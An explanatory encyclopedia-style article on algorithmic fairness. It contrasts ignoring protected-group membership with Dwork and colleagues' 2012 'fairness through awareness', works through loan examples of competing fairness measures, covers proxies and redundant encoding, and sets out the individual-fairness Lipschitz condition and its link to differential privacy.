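# Fairness through awareness: using protected-group membership to define, test and enforce fair decisions

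## Protected groups, automated decisions and the rule of ignoring membership

Fairness through awareness is an approach to preventing discrimination by systems that make decisions about people, such as credit scores, hiring filters and software that selects online advertisements. It is named after a 2012 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues. The approach opposes the simpler and more familiar policy of keeping race, sex, religion and similar traits out of the system. Its supporters argue that this policy fails, and many go further than the 2012 paper by arguing that nobody can define, test or enforce fairness between groups without knowing who belongs to which group.

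### Classifiers and protected groups

A classifier is a rule that takes information about a person and returns a guess or a decision, such as whether they will repay a loan, whether to interview them, or which advertisement to show them. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes how people usually build one. A learning algorithm finds patterns in past cases that link known outcomes to other recorded facts. The result is often a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a bad loan loses a bank six times what a good loan earns, the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of repaying is below about 86%.

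A protected group is a set of people who share a trait on which the law or a policy forbids discrimination. The protected traits vary with the kind of decision. For US employment, UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025) lists race, color, sex, religion, national origin, age, disability, genetic history and military service, while US credit law also covers marital status. People have used all of these traits as grounds for unjustified and systematic mistreatment. "Group membership" can mean either the fact that a person belongs to such a group or the label that records it. The two can differ because records contain errors and gaps and their categories are often coarse.

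### Blindness and two kinds of discrimination

The obvious safeguard is to leave group membership out of the system, a policy that computer scientists call blindness, or fairness through unawareness. It is appealing because a bank that deletes the column for race cannot consult it, and an inspector can confirm the deletion by reading the list of inputs.

Blindness also fits a common view of what discrimination is. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, identify two theories underlying US discrimination law. Under the anticlassification theory, sorting people by a protected trait is itself wrong, so blindness follows almost directly. Under the antisubordination theory, the law should work against practices that keep disadvantaged groups in a lower position, which may require decision-makers to consider group membership. Many designers of algorithms go further than either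 theory requires and assume that the law bans protected classifications in every context. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that the law is less of a barrier than they suppose.

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination, and ignoring group membership affects them very differently. One form, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected trait. A clear example is an employer who openly objects to women in the workplace and hires a man for that reason.

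A neutral rule has a disparate impact when it burdens a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that the job requires it, but the defense fails if a less discriminatory alternative exists, according to *New Executive Order Seeks to Limit Disparate-Impact Liability*, an article from the human-resources association SHRM. US enforcement of disparate impact has weakened. The federal consumer finance regulator decided in April 2026 to stop using the concept in credit cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026).

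Blindness to group membership prevents the most direct form of disparate treatment, in which a system uses the group label to make decisions. It does not prevent disparate impact, since a rule that never mentions a group can still disadvantage that group most. Its protection against disparate treatment may also be weak, because the remaining data often reveal the deleted label, a problem known as redundant encoding.

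### Three measures of fairness between groups

Judging whether a rule falls harder on one group requires a measure. Researchers have proposed dozens, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that they reduce to essentially three, which an invented example can define. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. The bank gives every applicant a score, either a 90% or a 10% chance of repaying, and lends to everyone with the higher score, without looking at group membership. The table includes how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid, which a real bank would never learn.

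| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would repay | 50 | 26 |
| Score of 90%: bank lends | 50, of whom 45 repay | 20, of whom 18 repay |
| Score of 10%: bank refuses | 50, of whom 5 would have repaid | 80, of whom 8 would have repaid |

Statistical parity requires that each outcome go to the same share of every group. The bank fails this test because it lends to 50% of group A and 20% of group B. A looser version has a long history in US employment. Under the four-fifths rule of 1978, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes the rule as a screening benchmark. The bank would also fall short of this benchmark, since group B's rate is 40% of group A's.

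Equal error rates require the system to wrongly refuse the same share of people who would have repaid in each group, and to wrongly accept the same share of those who would not have. Among people who would have repaid, the system wrongly refuses 5 out of 50 in group A (10%) and 8 out of 26 in group B (31%). Among people who would not have repaid, it wrongly accepts 10% in group A and about 3% in group B, so both differences disadvantage group B.

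Calibration requires that people with the same score repay at the same rate in every group. The bank's scores meet this requirement exactly. Of the people with a score of 90%, nine in ten repay in both group A and group B, and the lower score is just as accurate for both.

So the same decisions pass one test and fail two. The bank could reach statistical parity by lending to 30 more people in group B, but all of them would have to come from those with a 10% score, and only about 3 would repay. The bank would then be lending to 39% of the people in group B who will default, compared with 10% in group A. Borrowers in the two groups would also no longer repay at the same rate, with 45 of 50 repaying in group A and 21 of 50 in group B.

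The three measures conflict because the groups repay at different underlying rates, called base rates (second row of the table). When base rates differ, the measures generally cannot all hold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved the best-known version of this result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a score is calibrated within each group, the people who repay can have the same average score in both groups, and likewise the people who do not, only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. In the table, the people who would repay have an average score of 82% in group A and 65% in group B. Even a score that only nearly meets all the conditions must come from a situation close to one of the two exceptions. The result applies whether software or a human judge produces the score.

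More recently, *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proved a stricter result. When base rates are unequal, no score can satisfy even two of the three measures unless it is perfect or carries no information about the outcome. These results concern measures applied to the same score or the same decision. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that their proof of the conflict between calibration and equal error rates does not rule out using a calibrated score to make yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates. Achieving both usually requires a different threshold for each group.

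Mathematics therefore doesn't settle which measure should take priority, and the choice has been disputed publicly. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, does not take race as an input (*Algorithmic Fairness*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Both were right about the numbers, but philosophers still disagree about what they imply for fairness. Brian Hedden holds that calibration within groups is necessary for fairness, while Hellman treats an uneven balance of errors as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as proof of it. Leaving race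 out of the inputs did not settle the dispute, and both sides needed to know the defendants' race to make their case.

### The 2012 paper and its occasion

*Fairness Through Awareness*, the paper that gave the approach its name, predates the COMPAS dispute. Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel, who worked at Microsoft, IBM and the University of Toronto, circulated it under that title in 2011, before publication. They began with advertising and took their motivating example from a newspaper.

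On 4 August 2010, The Wall Street Journal's *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only* reported that Capital One was using calculations by a tracking firm, x+1, to decide which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its website. Without knowing visitors' names, x+1 read the information that passed between a visitor's computer and the web page, estimated the visitor's location, and used data from the research company Nielsen to place the visitor in one of 66 consumer segments. The Journal asked eight people to try the site. A young mother in Colorado, correctly assigned to a segment called "White Picket Fences", saw some of the least generous cards, which Capital One described as for people with average credit. A building contractor in the same state saw a single platinum card with no annual fee and no interest at first.

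Capital One said that visitors could apply for any card they liked and that it did not use the system in lending decisions. x+1 said that none of its credit-card services used data on gender, ethnicity or age. This claim of blindness may well have been true, but an official at the Federal Trade Commission told the newspaper that suggesting cards could still break the law if it steered minorities with solid credit into paying higher rates. The Journal documented no such case. The segment assigned to a white woman in North Carolina, whose husband is Black, suggests how race could enter without a label. Its members supposedly buy rap music and read a hip-hop magazine, and she called it stereotypical. Nielsen's segments are broad, and a single anecdote proves little about card offers. Still, if neither company held data on ethnicity, they could have compared the offers that Black and white visitors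 saw only by estimating ethnicity from other information.

Dwork and colleagues aimed to prevent steering. "Awareness" in their title means knowing which people are similar for the task at hand, but later writers often use the word to mean knowing and using group membership.

### Where someone may need group membership

A bank, a software developer and a regulator might each want to know who belongs to a protected group, for different reasons. They could use this information when setting the standard of fairness, training the system, deciding about a person, or auditing the results. The case for using it is much stronger at some of these stages than at others.

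Setting a standard requires knowledge about groups, though not necessarily a record of each person's membership. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering, while the most talented students in the rest of the population go into finance. An employer who is unaware of this and looks for economics graduates in both populations will miss the minority's most talented members, even if it hires from both at the same rate. This is a strong argument for awareness, since a standard that ignores such differences can select the wrong people. Acting on the knowledge is harder, because an employer who interprets the same degree differently for different groups has to know which group each applicant belongs to.

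In training, developers can use membership labels to alter the data or constrain the learning algorithm, and the finished system need not receive the labels. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that imposing a fairness measure at this stage can preserve the most accuracy, provided that the developer has access to the raw data. The case for using the labels in training is therefore largely practical, and depends on how much they improve fairness in a given application. Exaggerated fear of the law may also do the most damage at this stage, if Hellman is right that such fear keeps designers from making their algorithms as fair and accurate as they could.

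Using group membership is most contested in the decision itself. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan illustrate the choices with Federal Reserve data on the credit scores of about 174,000 Americans. Because the scores predict repayment somewhat better for white borrowers than for Black borrowers, a lender that wants equal error rates generally has to set a different cutoff for each race. An earlier analysis of the same data found that a single cutoff for everyone was the most profitable of three policies, followed by equal error rates and then equal acceptance rates. Under equal acceptance rates, the rate of wrong acceptances among Black applicants was more than three times the rate among Asian applicants. With separate cutoffs, two people with the same score can receive different decisions because of their race. That looks like disparate treatment, and anyone who defends it needs a stronger argument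 than that ignoring race fails to make decisions fair.

Auditing avoids this objection because the label can stay out of the decision. Dwork and colleagues note that their method can certify a classifier as fair, or expose it as unfair, using data that the classifier never sees. The credit-score study similarly used self-reported data on race from the Social Security Administration. Someone must still hold such records, which creates privacy risks. But the need for group labels, or a good estimate of them, is hard to dispute, because all three measures compare one group with another. Without the labels, the invented bank's books would show that 70 of 200 applicants received loans and 63 repaid them, but not that 50 of the loans went to one group and 20 to the other.

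## Why deleting the group label does not hide the group

Dwork and colleagues identify two ways a system can be unfair even without the group label. It can disadvantage a group whose members can be identified from the remaining data. Even if they can't be identified, the system can misjudge people because the same qualification may mean different things in different groups.

### Redundant encoding and redlining

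Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, half of whom belong to a protected group. One neighborhood contains 450 of the group's members and 50 of the other applicants. If the bank deletes the group label and then refuses everyone from that neighborhood, it rejects 90% of the group and 10% of everyone else. Someone who guessed membership from the address alone would be right about 900 of the 1,000 applicants.

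Dwork and colleagues describe redundant encoding as replacing an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. The best-known form is redlining, in which a lender denies or limits services to whole neighborhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of color.

The group doesn't have to be a majority of the people refused. Suppose instead that only 100 of the 1,000 applicants belong to it, and that the neighborhood contains 90 members and 90 others. Refusing the neighborhood still rejects 90% of the group and 10% of everyone else, even though only half the residents are members. Dwork and colleagues therefore object to cutting off any segment where the group's share is higher than in the population as a whole. A company could also do this without openly refusing anyone, by showing that segment an advertisement hostile enough to drive customers away.

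A lender screening its data for proxies might flag an item only if at least 90% of the people it describes belong to the group. In the two versions of the example, this rule would catch the first neighborhood and miss the second. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper from the online lender Upstart, proposes comparing how common the item is inside and outside the group. In both versions, members are nine times as likely as others to live in the neighborhood, so this test treats the two neighborhoods alike.

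Redlining suggests a lender who knows that neighborhood reveals group membership. Dwork and colleagues also worried about encodings of group membership that nobody has noticed, which a learning algorithm can use because they help it predict. They expected months or years of online activity to contain many of them. They wrote that deleting the Facebook fields for a man's sex and the sex he is interested in would almost surely not hide that he is gay.

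### How much other data reveal

The study they cited for that claim was small. Two MIT students, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, analyzed 4,080 Facebook profiles and published the results in 2009. They estimated a user's sexual orientation from the share of his friends who identified as gay men. *‘Too much information’* (Marcus, 2009) reports that this share was between 3 and 18.3 times higher for gay men than for straight men. But only 33 of the men in the data said they were gay, against 1,544 who said they were straight. The students then tested the method on ten men who had not declared an orientation but whom they knew to be gay, as DaniWeb reported from a Boston Globe article. The program identified all ten, but this test did not measure how many straight men it would misclassify. It did less well with women and with bisexual people.

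Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) provided stronger evidence in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They collected the Facebook Likes and demographic profiles of more than 58,000 volunteers, condensed the Likes into a smaller set of underlying dimensions, and used those to predict each person's traits. The predictions of sexuality, ethnicity and political attitudes were right in more than 80% of cases, according to a summary in *Toward Psychoinformatics*.

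Models can also predict a patient's race from medical images, although radiologists widely assumed that nobody could. This is more surprising than predicting social groups from Friends and Likes, which are social information. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

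The researchers then looked for an explanation and mostly failed to find one, so a hospital that wanted to remove the proxy would not know what to delete. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. One ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole image, and even images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels did better than chance.

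Some kinds of medical data reveal race less well. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could accurately predict age and sex, but not race, from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their limited success with race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups, and it did not carry over well to other institutions.

In at least one case, researchers traced much of the information about race in patient data to a measuring device. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) used four vital signs to predict the recorded race of 844 Black and 844 white intensive-care patients, matched on age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness. The AUC was 0.74. The most informative sign was blood oxygen measured by a pulse oximeter, which shines light through the skin and gives readings that vary with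 skin color. Models that used oximeter readings with heart and breathing rates reached an AUC of 0.72. Replacing the oximeter readings with oxygen levels measured through a line in an artery lowered it to 0.60.

A system can pick up a hidden trait even when it isn't trained to predict anything. In *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) withheld age and income from survey and census data and had an algorithm arrange people by the similarity of their remaining answers. One axis of the resulting map correlated with the withheld trait at up to 0.85. Five methods that are more widely used reached at most 0.44 on the same data. Companies use similar maps to sort customers into segments.

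### Hidden traits in text

Researchers have long tried to predict authors' traits from text, but *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that language models do it more accurately and on a larger scale than earlier methods. Employers who remove names from résumés may therefore be wrong to assume that the rest is neutral.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on résumés written for real job listings in Singapore. They took 100 résumés without names and made 40 versions of each, changing only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. The models identified both traits with F1 scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of its identifications that are correct.

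Languages were enough to identify ethnicity. Gender emerged from an accumulation of weaker clues, as the results for the model Gemini 3 Flash show:

| Information left in the résumé | F1 score for gender |
|---|---|
| Languages only | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.98 |

An employer who checked the items one by one could easily have judged most of them harmless. The test was also easy, since the researchers deliberately chose stereotypical markers, and human volunteers did about as well as the models once they had seen all four kinds.

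A language model can also add clues to group membership that were not in its input. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave several models the same 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles under 40 different names and asked for German résumés. They then deleted the names and neutralized gendered job titles. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could still tell whether the name had been male or female, with 82.5% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The main clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. The same classifier performed close to chance at distinguishing German from Turkish names.

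These inferences can be wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that six leading language models misjudged an author's age, and that their confidence did not match their accuracy. A wrong guess can still harm someone if a system treats them as a member of a group they don't belong to.

A model may also be able to recover a trait without acting on it. Leininger and colleagues state that their result is not evidence of discriminatory hiring. Tan and colleagues tested decisions and found that the models tended to favor résumés with Chinese and Caucasian markers over those with Malay and Indian ones. When each résumé competed against an unmarked version of itself, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by about 7 percentage points on average. Some activities might reasonably count as relevant to a job, but in a further test of four models that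 varied only the stated language, the Chinese-associated version won most often with all four, although none of the job listings explicitly required a language. The markers were strong, so I would not read the 7 points as an estimate of discrimination in real hiring.

### How proxies take over the label's weight

Deleting the label can also change how a system uses the remaining data. In the first neighborhood, 450 of the 500 residents belong to the group. Suppose that 50 members and 450 others live elsewhere, that 20% of members and 10% of others default on loans, and that where people live makes no further difference to their risk. A model with access to the label would give the neighborhood no weight.

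Without the label, the model estimates risk from where people live. The default rate is 19% in the neighborhood and 11% elsewhere, so the model adds 8 percentage points to the estimated risk of everyone who lives there. Its estimate for the 50 residents outside the group is almost twice their actual risk. On average, the model assigns members a risk of 18.2% and others 11.8%, so deleting the label removes only about a third of the original 10-point gap.

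Economists call this a proxy effect. It can arise when the rules forbid the use of race, gender or age but other variables, such as zip codes and credit scores, correlate with them. Banning those variables too would sacrifice any real information they carry. If living in the neighborhood did raise the risk of default by 2 points, the blind model would add 10 points, and the right correction would be to remove 8 of them and keep 2. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a method for removing proxy effects that avoids the loss of accuracy from an outright ban, and demonstrates it on data from a US system for profiling unemployed workers. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz likewise suggest requiring firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables.

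Separating the 8 points from the 2 requires data on group membership, as does finding proxies. Lenders that don't have this data usually estimate it. According to Sharma, lenders often look for proxies by combining expert judgment with rough statistical checks, and they typically remove the ones they find, which makes their predictions somewhat less accurate. Sharma proposes adjusting a proxy instead of removing it. For example, the length of a person's credit history helps predict repayment but also reveals age, so a lender could cap it at a certain number of years. However, this approach tests one variable at a time, so it would not catch a combination of weak clues like those in the Singapore résumés.

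### When the same evidence means different things

Hiding group membership more thoroughly can fail too. The 2012 paper shows why with the example of a minority whose most talented students choose engineering, while the majority's most talented choose finance. The paper gives no figures, but invented ones make the problem clear.

| | Economics graduates | Engineering graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Minority (100 people) | 50, of whom 2 are highly talented | 50, of whom 18 are highly talented |
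| Majority (900 people) | 450, of whom 162 are highly talented | 450, of whom 18 are highly talented |
| Everyone | 500, of whom 164 are highly talented | 500, of whom 36 are highly talented |

In this example, half of each group studied economics and half studied engineering, so a person's degree does not redundantly encode their group membership. One person in five is highly talented in both groups. An employer that cannot see membership will recruit the economists, because 33% of them are highly talented, compared with 7% of the engineers. This satisfies statistical parity because the employer accepts half of each group, but it recruits 162 of the majority's 180 highly talented people and only 2 of the minority's 20. The employer also loses, because recruiting economists from the majority and engineers from the minority would have brought in 180 highly talented people instead of 164.

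A complete reversal like this is probably rare, and Dwork and colleagues offer it as a thought experiment, but milder versions do occur. In the intensive-care data, the typical oximeter reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for white patients, while the arterial measurements were almost identical, at 97.6% and 97.4%. The same oximeter reading could therefore indicate slightly less oxygen in a Black patient. The device's error helps to reveal race, but a model that doesn't take race into account may still estimate oxygen levels less accurately.

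### What blindness achieves

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that deleting the group label reduces explicit bias. Deleting it can also weaken the influence of group membership when the available proxies are imperfect. In the loan example, the gap in estimated risk shrank from 10 points to 6.4.

For deleting the group label to be enough, the remaining data would have to reveal nothing about membership, even in combination, and people with the same data would have to be equally likely to repay, whatever their group. Every group would then have the same mix of characteristics, and each characteristic would imply the same chance of repayment, so the groups would repay at the same overall rate. Deleting the label is therefore a complete solution only where the groups don't differ in the outcome being predicted.

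A lender with a more limited aim could rely on the second condition alone. It might accept different approval rates as long as group membership carries no weight of its own, directly or through a proxy. If income, debts and payment history already capture everything relevant that the label could add, deleting the label does not change the predictions. That is more plausible for a lender with detailed financial records than for one that knows little more than an address. To check, the lender would have to compare repayment across groups among applicants with similar records, which requires the label or an estimate of it.

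## The 2012 definition: similar people must have similar chances

The definition that Dwork and colleagues proposed in place of blindness is also based on comparing applicants with similar records. If two people are similar for the task at hand, a decision system must give them similar chances of each outcome. Researchers now usually call this individual fairness. *FairExpand* (2025), which extends it to data about networks, lists earlier applications in healthcare, search engines, recommender systems and the prediction of reoffending.

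### The condition

The framework has four parts. V is the set of people, and A is the set of possible outcomes, such as approving or refusing a loan, or the different credit cards a website could show. The classifier M assigns each person x a list of probabilities M(x), one for each outcome, and then draws the outcome at random using those probabilities. The metric d gives the distance d(x, y) between any two people, which is 0 if they are equivalent for the task and larger the more they differ.

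Each task needs its own metric. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), Dwork gave the example of advertisers of hair products, who may sensibly distinguish between people in ways that would be illegal for advertisers of financial products.

The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, meaning a limit on how fast the output of a function can change as its input changes. Later papers often multiply the right-hand side by a constant that sets how strict the rule is. In the 2012 version the scale of the metric does that job.

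Drawing decisions at random avoids sharp cutoffs. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants with a credit score of 700 or more. An applicant with a score of 700 will get a loan and one with 699 will not, even though they are almost identical. Without randomness, a system can only treat two people identically or as differently as possible. Randomness lets the chance of a loan rise gradually with the score. However, the definition guarantees only similar chances, so two people who each have a 50% chance can still receive different decisions.

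The condition prevents some abuses that a comparison of group rates would miss. In what Dwork and colleagues call reverse tokenism, for example, a bank rejects an excellent applicant from outside the protected group so that it can point to that person whenever a member of the group complains of discrimination. The condition stops the bank from singling anyone out this way, because it has to give similar applicants nearly the same chance.

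The condition alone is easy to meet, since a bank that refuses everyone satisfies it. It also gives no protection if the metric places all people at the maximum distance from each other, because any treatment is then allowed, including open discrimination. The mathematics works with any metric, even a wrong one, so the protection depends on having the right distances. Obtaining them is among the hardest parts of the proposal.

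### Two ways to compare chances

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. Total variation distance adds up the differences in probability across all the outcomes and halves the sum:

Dtv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, this is the difference between two people's chances of approval. It is never more than 1, so it fits a metric that runs from 0 for equivalent people to 1 for completely different ones. Dwork and colleagues regard the need for such a scale as a weakness.

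The alternative compares ratios. For each outcome, it divides the larger of the two probabilities by the smaller and takes the logarithm, and the distance is the largest result:

D∞(P, Q) = max over a of log max(P(a)/Q(a), Q(a)/P(a))

If two people are at distance d, no outcome can be more than e^d times as likely for one as for the other. This relative measure has no maximum, so distances don't need one either. Distances far below 1 require nearly equal treatment, and distances far above 1 restrict treatment very little.

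The two measures can give very different distances for the same gap in percentage points. Chances of 50% and 55% are 0.05 apart in total variation, and so are chances of 1% and 6%. Under the relative measure, the first pair is about 0.11 apart and the second about 1.79, because one person in the second pair is six times as likely as the other to get the outcome. The relative measure therefore suits rare but serious outcomes, such as a fraud investigation. It is also stricter, since any classifier that meets the condition with the relative measure also meets it with total variation. Under the relative measure, if one person has no chance of some outcome, nobody at a finite distance from them can have any chance of it.

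### Minimizing the decision-maker's loss

Many classifiers satisfy the condition, and Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker choose among them. The decision-maker states how much it loses by giving each outcome to each person. The best fair classifier then solves this problem:

- minimize the expected loss, averaged over all the people
- subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x and y
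- with each person's probabilities at least 0 and adding up to 1.

With either measure, this is a linear program, a problem in which the quantity to minimize and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers can solve such problems efficiently, but the number of constraints grows quickly, because 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs. The solution covers only the people included in the linear program, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that extending it from a sample to a whole population is a further challenge.

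An invented case with three loan applicants shows what the program does. Using total variation, Ana and Ben are 0.1 apart, Ben and Carla are 0.4 apart, and Ana and Carla are 0.5 apart. The bank loses 2 if it refuses Ana, who would be a profitable customer. It loses 1 if it approves Ben and 2 if it approves Carla. If p_a, p_b and p_c are their chances of approval, the bank's total expected loss is

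2(1 − p_a) + p_b + 2p_c

Without the condition, the bank would approve Ana, refuse the other two and lose nothing. But Ana's and Ben's chances of approval would then differ by 1, although the two people are only 0.1 apart.

The bank can find the best fair solution by starting from refusing everyone, which gives a loss of 2. It can raise Ana's chance to 0.1 without changing anyone else's. From there up to 0.5, every increase for Ana requires an equal increase for Ben. This is still worthwhile because the bank saves 2 on Ana for every 1 it loses on Ben. Beyond 0.5, Carla's chance has to rise too, and the bank would lose 3 for every 2 it saved. It therefore stops at chances of 0.5 for Ana, 0.4 for Ben and 0 for Carla, with a loss of 1.4.

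Ana's chance of a loan falls by half, even though the bank wanted her as a customer. Ben's chance rises by 40 percentage points. The bank can still refuse Carla every time because she is far enough from the other two. Turning Ana away half the time adds 1 to the bank's loss, and sometimes lending to Ben adds 0.4.

The bank's losses determine whether the condition lowers some people's chances of a loan or raises other people's. If refusing Ana cost the bank 4 instead of 2, its first choice would be the same as before, but raising everyone's chances together would now save 4 for every 3 it lost, so the bank would keep raising them until Ana was certain to get a loan.

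| | Without the condition | Fair, if refusing Ana costs 2 | Fair, if refusing Ana costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's chance | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ben's chance | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Carla's chance | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bank's expected loss | 0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

None of this depends on which applicant belongs to a protected group. If Ana is the only one who does, the condition has halved the protected applicant's chance of a loan in the original case.

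The choice of D also matters. With the same distances and the relative measure, if the bank gave Ana any chance p, it would have to give Ben at least 0.90p and Carla at least 0.61p. That would cost the bank about 2.12p to save 2p, so the cheapest fair policy would be to refuse all three. A regulator that preferred the relative measure would need to set larger distances between people as different as Ana and Carla.

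### The data owner and the vendor

In the online advertising that prompted the paper, one company wants to classify people and another holds their data. Dwork and colleagues call the first the vendor and the second the data owner. They trust only the data owner, which runs the classifier. In their example, the vendor is Capital One and the data owner is x+1, the tracking firm that sorted visitors into 66 segments. Capital One would state its losses for each possible assignment, and x+1 would then solve the linear program, using a metric that a regulator might impose or a civil rights organization might propose. It would assign each visitor to a segment at random with the resulting probabilities.

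The vendor can base its losses on any market research, or even on prejudice, because the condition limits how much those losses can affect its decisions. A vendor that assigned a very large loss to serving some group would still have to treat the group's members much like anyone close to them under the metric.

The guarantee also holds after later processing. If two visitors have nearly the same chance of landing in each segment, any rule that chooses credit-card offers based only on a visitor's segment gives them nearly the same chance of each offer. If Capital One also used visitors' addresses, it could still discriminate.

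x+1 may not have deserved the trust. It provided its service to Capital One, so it would have had a commercial reason to please the company it was restraining.

### Differential privacy as a special case

Dwork was already well known for differential privacy, which guarantees that one person's data can change the probability of any published result only slightly. Quanta Magazine explains that this lets someone contribute her genetic information to a medical database without fear that anyone analyzing the database will learn which information is hers, or even whether she took part.

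The fairness condition becomes this guarantee if databases take the place of people. Let x and y be two possible versions of a database, and let M be a procedure that publishes a partly random answer, such as a count of patients with some noise added. The distance between two versions is a number ε multiplied by k, the number of records that appear in one version but not the other. With the relative measure, the condition becomes

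Pr[M(x) = a] ≤ e^(εk) × Pr[M(y) = a]

for every answer a. This is the standard definition of ε-differential privacy. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most about 1.11. For ten people's records the factor is about 2.72.

The privacy and fairness guarantees both use randomness to blur small differences, which makes the results somewhat less accurate for an analyst querying a database or a vendor assessing a customer. Privacy measures distance by the number of records that differ, which anyone can count, but fairness requires someone to judge how similar two people are. Dwork told Quanta Magazine that this makes fairness a much harder problem.

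The mathematical link does not make a fair classifier private. The data owner still sees everything, and Dwork and colleagues left open how well the Lipschitz condition could hide sensitive information from an advertiser.

### The cost when people differ in many ways

The linear program finds the smallest possible loss, but the size of that loss isn't known in advance. Dwork and colleagues limited the loss in one setting, where the classifier matches each person x with a randomly chosen person y from the same population and the loss is the distance between them. They used the exponential mechanism, a technique from differential privacy that chooses y with a probability proportional to e^(−d(x, y)), so it usually picks someone close to x.

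(The exponent should strictly be half as large. The weights have to be divided by their total, which also varies from person to person, and with the paper's formula the chances can differ by up to twice what the condition allows. Halving the exponent fixes this without changing the conclusions.)

How well the mechanism performs depends on the metric's doubling dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways people can differ. A ball of radius R is everyone within distance R of a given person. The doubling dimension is the smallest k for which 2^k balls of half the radius can cover any ball. If a credit score alone determines the distances, people lie along a line. Two intervals of half the length cover any interval, so k is 1. If two independent qualities matter, people are spread over a plane, where covering a disc takes seven discs of half the radius, so k is a little under 3.

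Dwork and colleagues prove that the average loss stays below a fixed limit, however large the population, if the doubling dimension is bounded and people are not too close together. For example, when people stand one unit apart along a line, the mechanism with the halved exponent matches each person with someone about 1.9 places away on average, whether there are a thousand people or a million.

The limit that Dwork and colleagues prove rises exponentially with k, though, and they left open whether it could be improved. They show that some increase is unavoidable, because in some populations every classifier that meets the condition with the relative measure has an average loss at least proportional to k. So when people differ in many independent ways, no method can always satisfy this kind of fairness with a small loss. They say that many metrics in machine learning have a low doubling dimension,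 but they do not measure it for lending or hiring.

### What "awareness" means in the paper

In the introduction to *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues say the awareness comes from the metric. The title reverses the phrase "fairness through blindness", however, so it sounds like a call to use group membership.

The Lipschitz condition does not refer to groups. A regulator could define distances for lending from income, debts and payment history alone, and a bank could then satisfy the condition without anyone knowing an applicant's race. *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (2023) argues that the 2012 method implicitly leaves sensitive information out of its predictions, and so satisfies fairness through unawareness. This is true for some metrics but not all, as the example of the engineers and the economists shows.

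In the invented figures for that example, 36% of the minority's engineers and 36% of the majority's economists are highly talented, compared with only 4% of the minority's economists and 4% of the majority's engineers. If the distance between two graduates is the difference between these shares, the minority's engineers and the majority's economists are at distance 0, and the employer must give them the same chance of a job. An employer that sees only degrees can't treat engineers differently from one another, or economists, so it can be fair only by giving all 1,000 graduates the same chance. An employer that also sees group membership can give the minority's engineers and the majority's economists a chance up to 32 percentage points higher than the rest.

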